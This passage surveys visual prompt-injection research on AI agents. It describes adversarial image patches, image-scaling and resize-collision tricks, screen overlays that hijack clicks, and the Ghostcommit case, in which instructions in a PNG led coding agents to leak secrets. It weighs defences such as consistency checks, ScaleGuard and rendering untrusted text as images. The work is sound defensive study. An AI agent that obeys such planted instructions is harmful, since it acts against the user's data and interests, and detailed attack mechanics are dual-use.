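Some agents check their own work. In one design that Wu and colleagues tested, an evaluator reads the record of a finished attempt. If it rejects the attempt, it writes feedback and the planner tries once more. In another design, called tree search, the planner proposes several actions, a value function scores them, and the agent takes the one with the best score.

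Both components could catch an attack, but both also read the page, so the attacker may be able to mislead them. The researchers separated these two effects by giving shielded components a clean caption and exposed components the caption that the attacker had manipulated.

| Added component | Planner attacked, nothing added | Planner attacked, component shielded | Both attacked | Only the component attacked |
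|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 31% | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Value function | 31% | 26% | 38% | 8% |

The edge weights explain the evaluator's results. The first attempt served the attacker in 31% of runs. The shielded evaluator accepted these attempts in 18% of all runs and rejected them in 13%. Without retries, this would have been a large improvement. But after a rejection, the planner tried again with the same manipulated caption in its input, and second attempts added 7 points, for a total of 25%.

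The exposed evaluator accepted more of the harmful first attempts, 21% instead of 18%. It also rejected some harmless attempts, and in 6% of runs its feedback directed the planner towards the attacker's goal. Second attempts account for the remaining 15 points of the 36% total. An attacker who reached only the evaluator succeeded 8% of the time, even though the only hostile input the planner received was the evaluator's feedback.

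The value function failed in a similar way. Tree search makes the planner propose actions it would not normally choose. Each additional action the agent considers gives the attacker another chance, because a misled value function can give a high score to an action that suits the attacker.

These differences are small for a test of this size. A change from 31% to 25% amounts to 12 tasks out of 200, and the 31% figure has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The comparisons are somewhat more reliable than that margin suggests, because each condition used the same tasks. Two quite different components also produced the same pattern, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its exact size.

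Shielding the evaluator is also harder outside a laboratory. The researchers could give it a clean caption because they knew which picture they had altered, which a developer wouldn't know. A developer could instead show the evaluator only the user's request and the list of the agent's actions, but it might then be unable to tell whether the agent had bought the right glasses. In the study of multi-agent pipelines, the reviewing agents partly filtered out the effects of one type of attack, but every type still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

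### A defence with a calculated limit

Wu and colleagues tried several defences against the attack on the open-weight captioner. Telling the planner to rely on images over captions and to ignore planted instructions did not help, nor did telling it to stop when it detected an inconsistency. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text before the planner read it lowered the attack success rate from 31% to 27.5%.

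A consistency check worked far better. GPT-4o captioned each picture on the page separately, and its caption replaced the captioner's whenever the two disagreed. The attack success rate fell almost to zero. The check requires many extra model calls, one for every picture, and 70% of the pages in the test had more than ten pictures.

An attacker who knew about the check could target GPT-4o's captions instead. The researchers could estimate the damage without running this attack by reusing the edge weight they had already measured in the self-captioning agent. The attacker could control up to 38% of GPT-4o's captions, so the ASR through this route could be at most 38%. A defence with an ASR near zero against one attack may therefore have a much higher limit against another.

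The 38% applies only to attacks that go through the captions. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a consistency check against a newer attack that alters a picture so that the planner selects the attacker's item. The check lowered the attack's ASR only from 91.9% to 90.5%, while the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 100% to 92.5%. The models differed from those in the 2024 tests, but the check failed mainly because it protects the edge that carries captions, which this attack does not need to change.

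Defences against planted text can also work at one entry point and fail at another. Sakib and colleagues tested three models on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a defence that repeats the user's request to the model. It reduced the attack success rate through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but through tool descriptions the rate was 51.1% without the defence and 54.6% with it. A filter that withheld tools from the model stopped both attacks completely, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

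### A ceiling for components, a floor for attackers

An edge weight is an upper bound with respect to the components that come after it, but only a lower bound with respect to the attacker, because researchers have to measure it with the attacks they know. A better attack can raise the weight without any change to the agent. Wu and colleagues likewise describe their own attacks as a "lower bound of risks".

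Attacks on captions have improved. In *CaptionFool* (2026), Parekh made captioning models produce chosen captions 94% to 96% of the time by changing 7 of an image's 577 patches. Attacks on the captioner in the 2024 tests already succeeded 92% of the time, so this result does not change the estimated risk much for open-weight captioners.

The change is larger for closed models, whose developers keep the parameters secret. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used almost exactly the same limit on pixel changes as Wu and colleagues and computed the changes on public models. GPT-6 Astra described the altered picture as the attacker wanted in 60% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 61% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 97%. The attack was weak against both GPT models when it used a quarter of the permitted pixel change.

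Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report similar results for GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their attack succeeded up to 93% of the time when the picture was prepared without querying the target model, and up to 97% when it was prepared with queries.

An agent that relied on one of these models for its captions would probably have an edge weight well above the 2024 figure of 0.38, and the limit on the consistency check would rise with it. A developer therefore shouldn't reuse the old number, but the new rates aren't edge weights either, because both studies showed the models whole pictures on their own, without connecting the models to an agent. The rates are relevant to an agent that captions each picture separately, but much less so to one that sees the picture only as a small part of a screenshot.

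Attackers can also adapt to a particular defence. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) revised legible pop-ups using feedback from each defence, and their attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

Even a perfect set of weights would, like the ASR itself, leave out the chance that an agent encounters the planted content. It would also count every successful attack equally, whether the agent adds emojis to a comment or buys the wrong item. A developer who wants to rank entry points by expected harm would have to estimate the chance of an encounter and the severity of each attack separately.

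### What an attacker can do with one small region

Newer results show that pictures are more than a minor concern for agents without captioners that are built on open-weight models, despite the earlier 10% success rate through the screenshot alone.

In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who controls a single region of a trusted page, such as an advertisement or a merchant's product picture. The region measured about 300 by 300 pixels on a 720p screenshot, or roughly a tenth of the area if the screenshot is 1,280 by 720. The attacker could not change the rest of the page, its code or the user's request. The researchers used 163 tasks from real websites and counted an attack as successful only if the agent chose both the exact action and the exact page element the attacker wanted.

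| Agent and model | ASR |
|---|---|
| SeeAct with Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 70.2% |
| SeeAct with LLaVA 1.6 | 90.4% |
| SeeAct with Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.6% |
| SeeAct with Phi-4 Multimodal | 97.2% |
| OpenClaw with Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 98.5% |

SeeAct is a research framework for web agents, and OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Preparing one picture took about an hour of computing on average, which is little for an attacker whose advertisement will reach many agents.

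Dai and colleagues also showed 30 people pairs of screenshots, one with their new attack and one with an older attack, and asked which looked malicious. The participants picked the new attack in only 22 of 300 comparisons. This shows that the new attack is less conspicuous than the older ones, several of which put obvious text on the page. People might still notice it on its own, and the researchers acknowledge that the altered region can be visible against a plain, light background.

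The success rates come from saved screenshots and cover one decision at a time. Han and colleagues also tested their attack over whole tasks, running SeeAct with five open-weight models on 1,710 tasks across 13 real websites. They replaced one picture inside their own browser, so no other visitor saw it. The agent clicked on the attacker's item in 90.0% of cases, and in 86.9% it went on to complete the purchase, booking or other selection. The agent rarely changed its choice after the click. Login pages, pop-ups or loading errors stopped most of the runs that ended between the click and completion.

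They also tried their attack in VisualWebArena and reran the older attack by Wu and colleagues for comparison. The new attack succeeded about 96% of the time and the older one about 9%. The older attack had reached 31% in its own study, which used a different planner and definition of success, so the gap between 9% and 96% overstates the progress since 2024. Still, the earlier figures were clearly far from the worst case.

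The attack's success depends on the size of the picture, as the 2024 tests had suggested. Han and colleagues prepared separate attacks for three sizes, and the success rate rose from 62.8% when the picture covered 2% of the screenshot to 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. The seller's photo of reading glasses in the earlier example would cover about 8%. A site could lower the risk by showing agents smaller pictures, but most attacks still succeeded at the smallest size tested.

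A separate study of phone agents, also called *MIRAGE* (2026), similarly found that attacks worked best in apps where content from other users fills much of the screen. Attacks succeeded at least 30% of the time in Amazon, X, Facebook and Temu, and less often in messaging and media apps such as WhatsApp and Spotify. A developer could therefore use the share of the screen that outsiders control as a rough estimate of risk before running any attacks.

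Both web attacks required full access to the target model's parameters to prepare the picture. Pictures that Dai and colleagues computed on LLaVA had an ASR of 8.4% on GPT-5.4 and 13.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are both closed models. The ASR of Han and colleagues' attack dropped to between 4.5% and 23.8% on an unrelated family of open models. It stayed at 81.2% to 93.5% when the attack was moved between closely related models, so a company that fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result secret may gain little protection.

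The low rates for closed models are somewhat reassuring, but they come from an attack that was not designed to transfer to other models. The captioning tests, with rates of 60% to 97%, measured an easier task, since the attack only had to make a model misdescribe a picture, not make an agent click a particular button because of a picture in the corner of its screen. A developer with a closed model needs to know which of these two behaviors the agent depends on, and then test that edge with the model in use.

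## Do the user, the security check and the model see the same picture?

A picture can change several times on its way to the model. When a seller uploads a product photo, the marketplace may store a smaller copy, the browser scales that copy to fit the page, and the agent's software takes a screenshot of the page. The software or the model's provider may then shrink the screenshot before the vision encoder divides it into patches. The entry point is at the end of this chain, because only instructions in the version the model receives can steer the agent. The earlier changes can remove an instruction that was in the seller's file or reveal one that nobody could find there.

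People and security checks often see an earlier version than the model does. The user sees the page as the browser draws it, and a filter may scan the file as the seller uploaded it. The faint overlays on Android phones similarly exploited the difference between what a screenshot records and what a person can see. Commercial browsers have had the same kind of problem. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* relays a report from the security team at Brave, a browser company, about hidden instructions in the screenshots that Perplexity's Comet and other AI browsers read.

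### How shrinking changes a picture

Suppose the software shrinks a picture from 2,048 to 512 pixels a side. Each pixel in the small picture replaces a block of 4 × 4 = 16 pixels in the large one. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour resizing, copies one pixel from each block and discards the other 15, so the model never receives them.

In an image-scaling attack, an attacker who knows which pixels survive downscaling writes a message in those pixels and leaves an ordinary photo in the rest. A person who opens the file sees the photo, perhaps with some fine speckle, and approves it, while the model receives the message.

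Other methods blend pixels. Each new pixel is then a weighted average of the old ones,

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆,

with weights that add up to 1. Take a block of light grey pixels with the value 200, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and suppose the attacker wants the new pixel to be black.

| Method | Pixels that count, out of 16 | Result if the attacker blackens one of them | Pixels the attacker must blacken for a black result |
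|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bilinear, using only the four closest pixels | 4 | 150 | 4 |
| Area averaging over the whole block | 16 | 187.5 | 16 |

With area averaging, the attacker can make black text appear in the resized picture only by blackening whole blocks of the original, which a person would notice. Bicubic and Lanczos resizing, which are also common, blend a wider neighbourhood of pixels with unequal weights, some of them negative. Their protection depends partly on whether the software widens the neighbourhood as the picture shrinks. If it doesn't, some pixels still have no effect on the result while others have a large one.

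### How well scaling attacks work

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) tested an attack that adapts to the model's answers. The program slightly altered a large picture, sent it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the answer and adjusted the picture, for up to 50 rounds. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, against 32.1% for fixed attacks, which don't adapt. Neither number appears in the results, which include no test of fixed attacks. The results give 87 successes in 100 trials for one search method and 91 in 100 for another, all on one model and 20 images.

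Resizing may not explain these successes. The rate stayed between 86% and 92% across nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing, although an attack that depends on which pixels survive should be very sensitive to the method. The paper also reports no control in which the model received the altered pictures at full size. Some of the successes may therefore be ordinary adversarial perturbations that would have worked without shrinking. The paper's rate of unintended answers is also exactly the same as its attack success rate, so a success may mean only that the answer changed, which is a much weaker result than an agent obeying a hidden instruction.

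Zeeshan and Satti call the changes imperceptible, but they report no test with people. The typical change (root mean square) averaged 8.5% of the pixel range for one search method and 6.9% for the other. By comparison, Wu and colleagues limited the change in any pixel value to about 6%.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of size better in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They generated pictures of textures such as woven fabric and dense foliage, in which the broad pattern of light and dark spelled out an instruction. They asked each model to describe the picture and report any text, once at 512 pixels a side and once after Lanczos resizing to a smaller size. An attack counted as successful only if the model missed the instruction in the large version and reported it in the small one.

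The researchers ran 300 cases on each of four closed models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. Success rates ranged from 54.3% to 62.7% at 64 pixels a side and fell quickly at larger sizes.

| Pixels a side after shrinking | Original pixels per new pixel | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 | 16 | 17.68% |
| 224 | 5.2 | 6.85% |
| 336 | 2.3 | 5.60% |

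Few agents would shrink a whole screenshot to 64 pixels a side, because the page would become unreadable, and the researchers describe this size as a stress test. The low rates at 224 and 336 pixels are therefore more relevant to ordinary use. But an attacker who aimed at 336 pixels from the start might achieve higher rates, because the researchers trained their image generator on pictures that worked at 64 pixels and then tested its output at other sizes.

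The agents also reported hidden instructions far more often than they acted on them. When the researchers put the pictures on web pages, the share of runs in which the agent reported the hidden instruction rose from 37.3% to 67.7% with Gemini 3 Flash and from 12.7% to 30.3% with GPT-4o. The share in which the agent took an action that served the attacker rose only from 2.33% to 4.00% with Gemini 3 Flash and from 1.67% to 3.67% with GPT-4o. Over 300 cases, those increases amount to five or six runs for each agent, too few to establish that the pictures changed the agents' actions.

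### Details that vanish before the model receives them

Scaling attacks show the model something that the person misses, but resizing can also remove something that the person sees. Suppose a method averages pixels in pairs, and two neighbouring pixels both have the value 200. If someone changes them to 240 and 160, the average is still 200. The full-size image now has a visible stripe, while the resized one is unchanged.

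Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, turned this into a general method. Resizing software usually stores its weights as whole numbers, so the researchers can search for patterns of whole-number changes that the weights cancel exactly. For bicubic resizing to half size, the smallest such pattern across a row is (1, −3, 3, −1). The filter gives the four pixels closest to each new pixel weights of 29, 111, 111 and 29 parts in 256, and when the pattern falls on those four,

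29 × 1 + 111 × (−3) + 111 × 3 + 29 × (−1) = 0.

The sums for the neighbouring new pixels are also zero. Multiplying the pattern by 20 makes it visible, and repeating it over several rows produces a mark. In one example, a picture with three marks and a picture with two are bit-for-bit identical after shrinking.

No model can tell such a pair apart, because the two pictures supply identical visual tokens. Each possible answer therefore has the same probability for both pictures (see the next-token formula in the first section), and asking the model to look again or reason for longer cannot help. Cakiroglu and colleagues made 45 pairs for three open models, and all 45 produced identical visual tokens. None of the 147 control attempts did, including those that used patterns of the same strength and position that the weights don't cancel.

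Earlier research cited in the paper found area averaging resistant to image-scaling attacks, and the table above shows why. But area averaging allows exact collisions at whole-number ratios, and none of the filters tested in the paper prevented them at every ratio. Switching to averaging makes it harder to smuggle a message in, but doesn't ensure that the model receives everything the user can see.

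A collision is less useful to an attacker than a hidden message because the model receives nothing new. In principle, a seller could use one to show human customers a detail that their agents never receive. A reviewer who later opened the full-size photo would see the detail and blame the model for missing it. The demonstrations so far are much simpler. The researchers resized 200 ordinary benchmark images to a suitable size and got 48 working pairs, only eight of which had clearly legible marks.

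The conditions are narrow too. The researchers examined 20 bicubic settings and found collisions only in the 17 with whole-number ratios. The construction does not work on systems that pass pictures on at their original resolution. An attacker who sends a file directly can choose its dimensions to get a whole-number ratio, but a seller whose photo first passes through a browser and a screenshot has much less control over the ratio.

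### An image that the reviewers skipped

The check and the model can also differ because the check never opens the picture. In July 2026, the academic ASSET Research Group demonstrated this with Ghostcommit, an attack on coding agents. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The attacker submits a pull request, a proposal to add changes to a software project. It contains a PNG image with written instructions and an AGENTS.md file, which tells coding agents how to work on the project and refers them to the image.
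2. A reviewer reads the code, finds nothing wrong and skips the image.
3. Later, a developer gives a coding agent an ordinary task in the project. The agent reads AGENTS.md, opens the image and follows the instructions.
4. The agent reads files that contain secrets, such as passwords, and writes the secrets into the project's code in disguised form, where the attacker can collect them.

Anyone who opened the image could read the instructions, so the attack needs no resizing trick or computed perturbation. It works because the review covers the code, while the agent can read the whole project. The review also happens before the agent starts its task, so nobody is looking at the image when it enters a model's input.

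The outcome depended on the harness, the software that wraps the model and decides which files to load and which rules to trust. Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets when it ran in Cursor and in Antigravity. In Anthropic's Claude Code, it read the same instructions but refused to follow them, as did every other model the group tried there. Malwarebytes doesn't report the number of runs for each tool, so the comparison shows that the harness can change the result but not how often each tool would fail. The entry point was open in Claude Code too, since the instructions reached the model, and the user was safe because the model refused.

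### Checking exactly what the model receives

A security check should inspect exactly what the model receives. For pictures, the developer can do all the resizing and conversion first, then give the same finished image to the check and the model. If a person has to approve the picture, the preview should show that image too. For a coding agent, the check should run when the agent opens a file and cover every type of file the agent can open.

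This is harder when the provider shrinks pictures on its own servers. If the provider documents an image size that it passes on unchanged, the developer can send images at that size. Keeping the resizing method secret is a poor alternative, since Cakiroglu and colleagues cite research in which outsiders worked out a model's preprocessing by querying the model.

Some models also receive several versions of one picture. VisualPRM-8B, one of the three models in the collision tests, cuts a large picture into nine tiles and adds a thumbnail of the whole picture at one-sixth of the original width and height. A security check for this kind of model has to read all ten images, because text that is unreadable in the tiles might appear in the thumbnail.

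A developer who doesn't know which size the model will receive can test several. Zhao and colleagues built ScaleGuard, a detector that compares the full-size picture with nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three resizing methods. It rejects the picture if text that is missing at full size keeps appearing in the smaller versions. On 70 attack pictures, it cut the attacks' success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. After they retrained their generator on pictures that had evaded the detector, the attacks' success rate on 40 new pictures was 42.5% without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it.

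The detector rejected none of 70 clean pictures, but its true false alarm rate could still be about 4%. It also needs ten readings of every picture. The measured benefit depends on the judge. A stricter judge put the success rate on the same 70 pictures at 15.7% without the detector and 5.7% with it.

In a test on 100 pictures, cleaning the picture barely changed the attack's success rate, which was 68% with no defence and between 67% and 69% after area averaging, blurring, compression or similar treatment. These treatments remove fine detail, but the instruction is in the coarse pattern that survives shrinking. They might do more against an attack that relies on a few isolated pixels, but the study did not test this.

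Even a check that receives the right image can misread it. Text-recognition software still misses adversarial perturbations. A second model may interpret the same pixels differently from the planner, and the same perturbation may also work on a copy of the planner. The rule also doesn't catch collisions, because a check that receives only the shrunken picture is missing the same details as the model. Finding collisions requires comparing the shrunken picture with the original.

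### Between the screenshot and the click

An accurate screenshot can also pass the check but be out of date by the time the agent acts on it, because the screen may change during the several seconds the model takes to choose an action. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the delay between screenshot and action with Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks in OSWorld, a test environment with ordinary desktop software. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Xu then changed the screen one second after the screenshot and recorded whether the agent's click landed on something the attacker controlled. Each figure in the table comes from 45 trials.

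| Change after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A window covers the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| A hidden window appears over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| A transparent layer covers the web page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

Xu also tried a small banner in the corner and a warning dialog in the middle of the screen, each in 45 trials on Claude. Neither captured a click. The banner was far from the button, and the dialog usually made the agent stop, which still kept it from finishing the task.

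Xu had placed the hidden window where Claude tends to click, and Qwen clicked slightly below it. The 0% for Qwen therefore does not mean that the model resisted the attack. An attacker who knew which model the user had could move the window to where that model tends to click.

These tests make the strong assumption that the attacker can already run code in the user's desktop session, for example through a malicious app or a compromised browser extension. Such an attacker could often read the user's files or send clicks without using an agent, so the 100% figures are weak evidence about the risk from a stranger who can only post on a website.

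Xu's defence takes a new screenshot just before the click. It compares the area around the target and the rest of the screen with the first screenshot, checks the list of open windows, and cancels the click if anything significant has changed. These steps take less than a tenth of a second. With Claude as the agent, the defence caught the change in all 180 trials in which something visible appeared, and it raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials. A change made after the new screenshot would still go unnoticed, but the attacker would have a fraction of a second to make it instead of several seconds.

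Those ordinary trials may have been easier than real browsing. The defence cancels a click if more than 0.2% of the screen changes, which is an area of about 64 by 64 pixels on a 1,920 by 1,080 display. An animated advertisement on the page with the reading glasses could easily change more than that and stop the agent. The developer could exclude the advertisement from the comparison, but the check would then miss changes in a region that an outsider controls.

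The defence missed the transparent layer in 44 of 45 trials because the new screenshot looked the same as the old one. The one detection came from an unrelated browser animation. The timing probably matters little in this attack, because an invisible layer could be on the page before the agent takes its first screenshot and still intercept the click. A script already running in the page, such as an advertiser's, might then be able to add the layer without any access to the desktop, although Xu did not test this. Xu suggests also comparing the page's DOM before the click, which would detect a layer added after the first screenshot but not one that was already there.

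## Are instructions in text or in images more likely to be obeyed?

An agent that reads both page text and screenshots can receive the same malicious instruction twice, once as text tokens and once as pixels. If models obey one form less often, a developer can lower the risk by delivering untrusted content in that form. A fair comparison needs the same words in both forms. The earlier VisualWebArena results, 40% for planted page text and 10% for an altered picture in a screenshot, don't provide one, because the text was legible and the picture contained only a perturbation.

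### Two findings that seem to conflict

Researchers have treated images as a weak spot of VLMs for some time. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) summarises two earlier results. FigStep, an attack that writes a harmful request into a picture, succeeded 82.5% of the time against open-source VLMs. On MM-SafetyBench, attacks with pictures raised the success rate of harmful requests from 5% to 77%. The usual explanation is that developers mainly use text to teach models to refuse harmful requests.

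Tests of prompt injection mostly point the other way. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang and colleagues found that models follow an injected instruction less often when it arrives as an image. They argue that the two findings are compatible because refusing harmful content and following instructions are separate behaviours, and both are weaker for images. Their argument can be written as

P(attack succeeds) = P(model follows the instruction) × P(model does not refuse, given that it would follow).

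In a jailbreak, the user wants the harmful answer and tells the model to do what the picture says. The first factor is therefore high for both text and images, and the attacker benefits from the model's weaker refusals for images. In a prompt injection, the user has asked for something else, and the attacker often wants an ordinary action such as sending an email. The model has little reason to refuse to send an email, so the first factor matters most, and it is lower for images.

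Newer results make the first finding less general. Balakrishnan and colleagues gave four models 1,000 harmful prompts, both as text and as pictures with a neutral request to follow the instructions shown. GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of the text prompts and at most 7.7% of the pictures, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 46.6% and 21.6%. Qwen3-VL-4B complied with text and pictures at almost equal rates, and Mistral Large 3 complied somewhat more often with text.

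Part of the gap between GPT-4o's rates for text and pictures comes from 229 prompts containing character strings that attackers had computed for text input. Without those prompts, the rates would still differ, at about 23% for text and 8% for pictures. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o refused the pictured requests or simply didn't act on them.

### When the text and the picture disagree

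Zhang and colleagues directly measured whether models favor instructions in text or in images, using 21 pairs of harmless but mutually exclusive instructions, such as replying in French or in German. They sent one instruction as text and the other as a picture, in both orders, with the same wording around each and no system prompt. They sent 420 of these queries to each of six models.

When the researchers sent only one instruction, as text or as an image, the models followed it nearly every time, so they could read the images and act on them. When a text instruction conflicted with one in an image, every model followed the text more often, from twice as often for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 300 times as often for Kimi-K2.6. The upper figure is very sensitive to chance, because a ratio of 300 in 420 queries means that the model followed the image only about once, and doing so once more would have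 halved the ratio.

This test had no attacker and no user with a task of their own, so it was simpler than the situation an agent faces. It shows whether a model is more likely to follow text or image instructions when nothing else indicates which instruction matters.

### Drawing untrusted text as a picture

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues used this preference to build a defence called Pictionary. Before the model reads any untrusted text, which in an agent means every tool result, the agent's software converts it to an image of black letters on a white background. The system prompt, the user's request and the tool descriptions remain text. Pictionary doesn't remove or reword anything, and it requires no change to the model.

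The researchers tested ten models with seven fixed attack templates. DirectInject puts the attack in a document the user supplies, while AgentDojo puts it in a tool result. For six of the models, they also pooled attacks from three sources: a small model trained to write short additions to an attack, an AI agent that rewrote whole attacks after seeing how the target responded, and seven human experts. The experts worked for 144 hours, cost about $20,000, and submitted 2,894 strategies, 386 of which worked on at least one model.

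Each cell below gives the attack success rate (ASR) with text, then with pictures.

| Model | DirectInject, fixed attacks | AgentDojo, fixed attacks | AgentDojo banking, pooled attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 14.3% → 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% → 0% | 1.5% → 0.8% | 97.6% → 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% | 0.8% → 0% | 19.0% → 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% → 0% | 29.2% → 7.7% | 83.3% → 31.0% |
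| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3% → 0% | 14.6% → 0% | Not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% → 7.1% | 50.8% → 12.3% | 77.8% → 40.0% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4% → 58.9% | 60.8% → 22.3% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% → 64.3% | 32.3% → 23.8% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% → 55.4% | 83.1% → 41.5% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% → 46.4% | 90.0% → 49.2% | 100% → 97.8% |

Models never obeyed instructions more often in images than in text, but how much less often they obeyed them varied widely by model. With fixed attacks, the Claude and GPT models obeyed image instructions in few or no cases, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite still obeyed in nearly half. Gemini had almost no protection against the pooled attacks.

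The pooled test counts a task as compromised if any attack in the pool succeeds, so it comes close to a worst case. It covers at most 45 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and each combination accounts for more than two percentage points. The improvements for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 therefore amount to about one combination each. These two models were also the best at resisting instructions in text, so a developer who already uses one of them has little evidence that Pictionary would help.

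Zhang and colleagues measured Claude Haiku 4.5's drop from 97.6% to 9.5% after telling the model that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. Under its default prompt, the attacks in the reported trials all failed, often because the model put off payments with missing details. The drop shows that pictures can protect an agent that acts on its own, but the 97.6% doesn't describe the model's ordinary behaviour.

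The success rates for pictures may also be too low, because the search for attacks was incomplete. On a larger set of AgentDojo tasks, the AI agent searched for picture attacks on GPT-5.4 mini, and the best one it found succeeded 4.0% of the time. The agent had also found an attack using text, which succeeded 21.3% of the time when the researchers drew the same words as a picture. The agent had therefore missed a much better attack when it searched using pictures, and a more determined attacker might find others.

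### What drawing the text costs

Pictures worked about as well as text in a customer-service test, where switching from text to pictures lowered the share of completed tasks by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points across three models. Two models had larger drops on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix real software faults. GPT-5.4 mini solved 66% with text and 56% with pictures, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 66% to 57%. Kimi-K2.6 solved 65% with both.

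The loss comes partly from how coding agents edit files. To change a line, the agent has to quote the existing line exactly, and a single misread underscore makes the edit fail. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of edits that failed because the quoted text did not match rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. Agents can try again after a failed edit, so the share of solved problems fell much less.

The same mistake can affect account numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 99.4% of all words correctly from pictures of AgentDojo pages, but only 92.7% of those containing a digit, an @ sign or the start of a web address. A misread account number could also make an attack fail, which would make the defence look more effective than it is. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues counted attempted attacks with wrong details as successes. The attack success rates for pictures rose by at most 6.2 points, so copying errors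 explain little of the gap.

Long tool results need to be split across several pictures. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 90% of a set of tasks with text but only 14% with a single tall picture. It often failed because Anthropic's service rejected the picture as too tall. Dividing the text into pages raised the completion rate to 99%. Pictures also increased the total cost of running the agents by 26% to 55% in the coding and customer-service tests.

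### Where the gap comes from

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to do what it is told. Developers mostly use written instructions at this stage, while images usually appear as something to describe or answer questions about.

To test whether instruction tuning causes this gap, the researchers compared four open-weight models before and after tuning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the attack success rate rose after tuning from 2.4% to 69.0% with text, but only from 0% to 4.8% with images. For InternVL3.5-1B, it rose from 14.3% to 90.5% with text and stayed at zero with images. InternVL3.5-38B fits the explanation less well, because its rates were already 50.0% for text and 2.4% for images before tuning, so the gap can exist without instruction tuning. The released versions of each model also differ in other parts of their later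 training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained three open-weight models to follow 12,379 ordinary instructions rendered as images. None of the examples contained an attack. After this training, the models' attack success rate on injections in images rose by 13 to 19 points. The researchers did not train comparison models on the same instructions as text, so the models may have become more obedient in general, not just to instructions in images.

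The experiment still shows a practical problem with Pictionary. Training models to operate computers may teach them, on purpose or by accident, to take instructions from the screen. A new version of a model could then lose much of its protection even if the agent's software stayed the same, so the agent's developer would have to measure the gap again after every upgrade.

Spoken instructions, like those in images, were obeyed less often than instructions in text. When Zhang and colleagues read the untrusted text aloud to two models that accept sound, the attack success rate fell from 27.3% to 1.3% on one and from 50.5% to 15.8% on the other. The gap therefore doesn't seem to be specific to vision.

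### The gap depends on the command and the page

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, asked six models questions about documents given either as text or as page images. Each document contained a command to add a marker after the answer, put the answer in a special format, or replace it with a fixed phrase.

| Model | Add a marker | Change the format | Replace the answer |
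|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 71.7% → 11.4% | 98.7% → 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0% | 72.1% → 0% | 29.5% → 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0% | 5.1% → 0% | 0.9% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 97.9% → 59.8% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% → 4.5% | 61.6% → 1.9% | 0.2% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% → 0.6% | 89.3% → 6.7% | 3.6% → 0% |

With page images, Qwen still obeyed 78% of the commands to replace its answer, so testing it only with added markers would wrongly suggest that page images nearly solve the problem. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed the reverse pattern, almost never replacing its answer but following the other two commands about half the time. Nothing in these tests was as serious as a payment, so the rates are better evidence of the gap than of the danger to users.

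Failure to read the commands doesn't explain the lower rates. Models often copied out a pictured command correctly and identified it as a command without carrying it out. They carried it out more often when the user authorised it, although the page image was the same. Qwen also obeyed a transcript of the page far more often than the page image itself. A developer who uses text recognition to prepare images for the planner may lose the protection that this lower obedience to images gives, because text recognition turns the attacker's words back into text.

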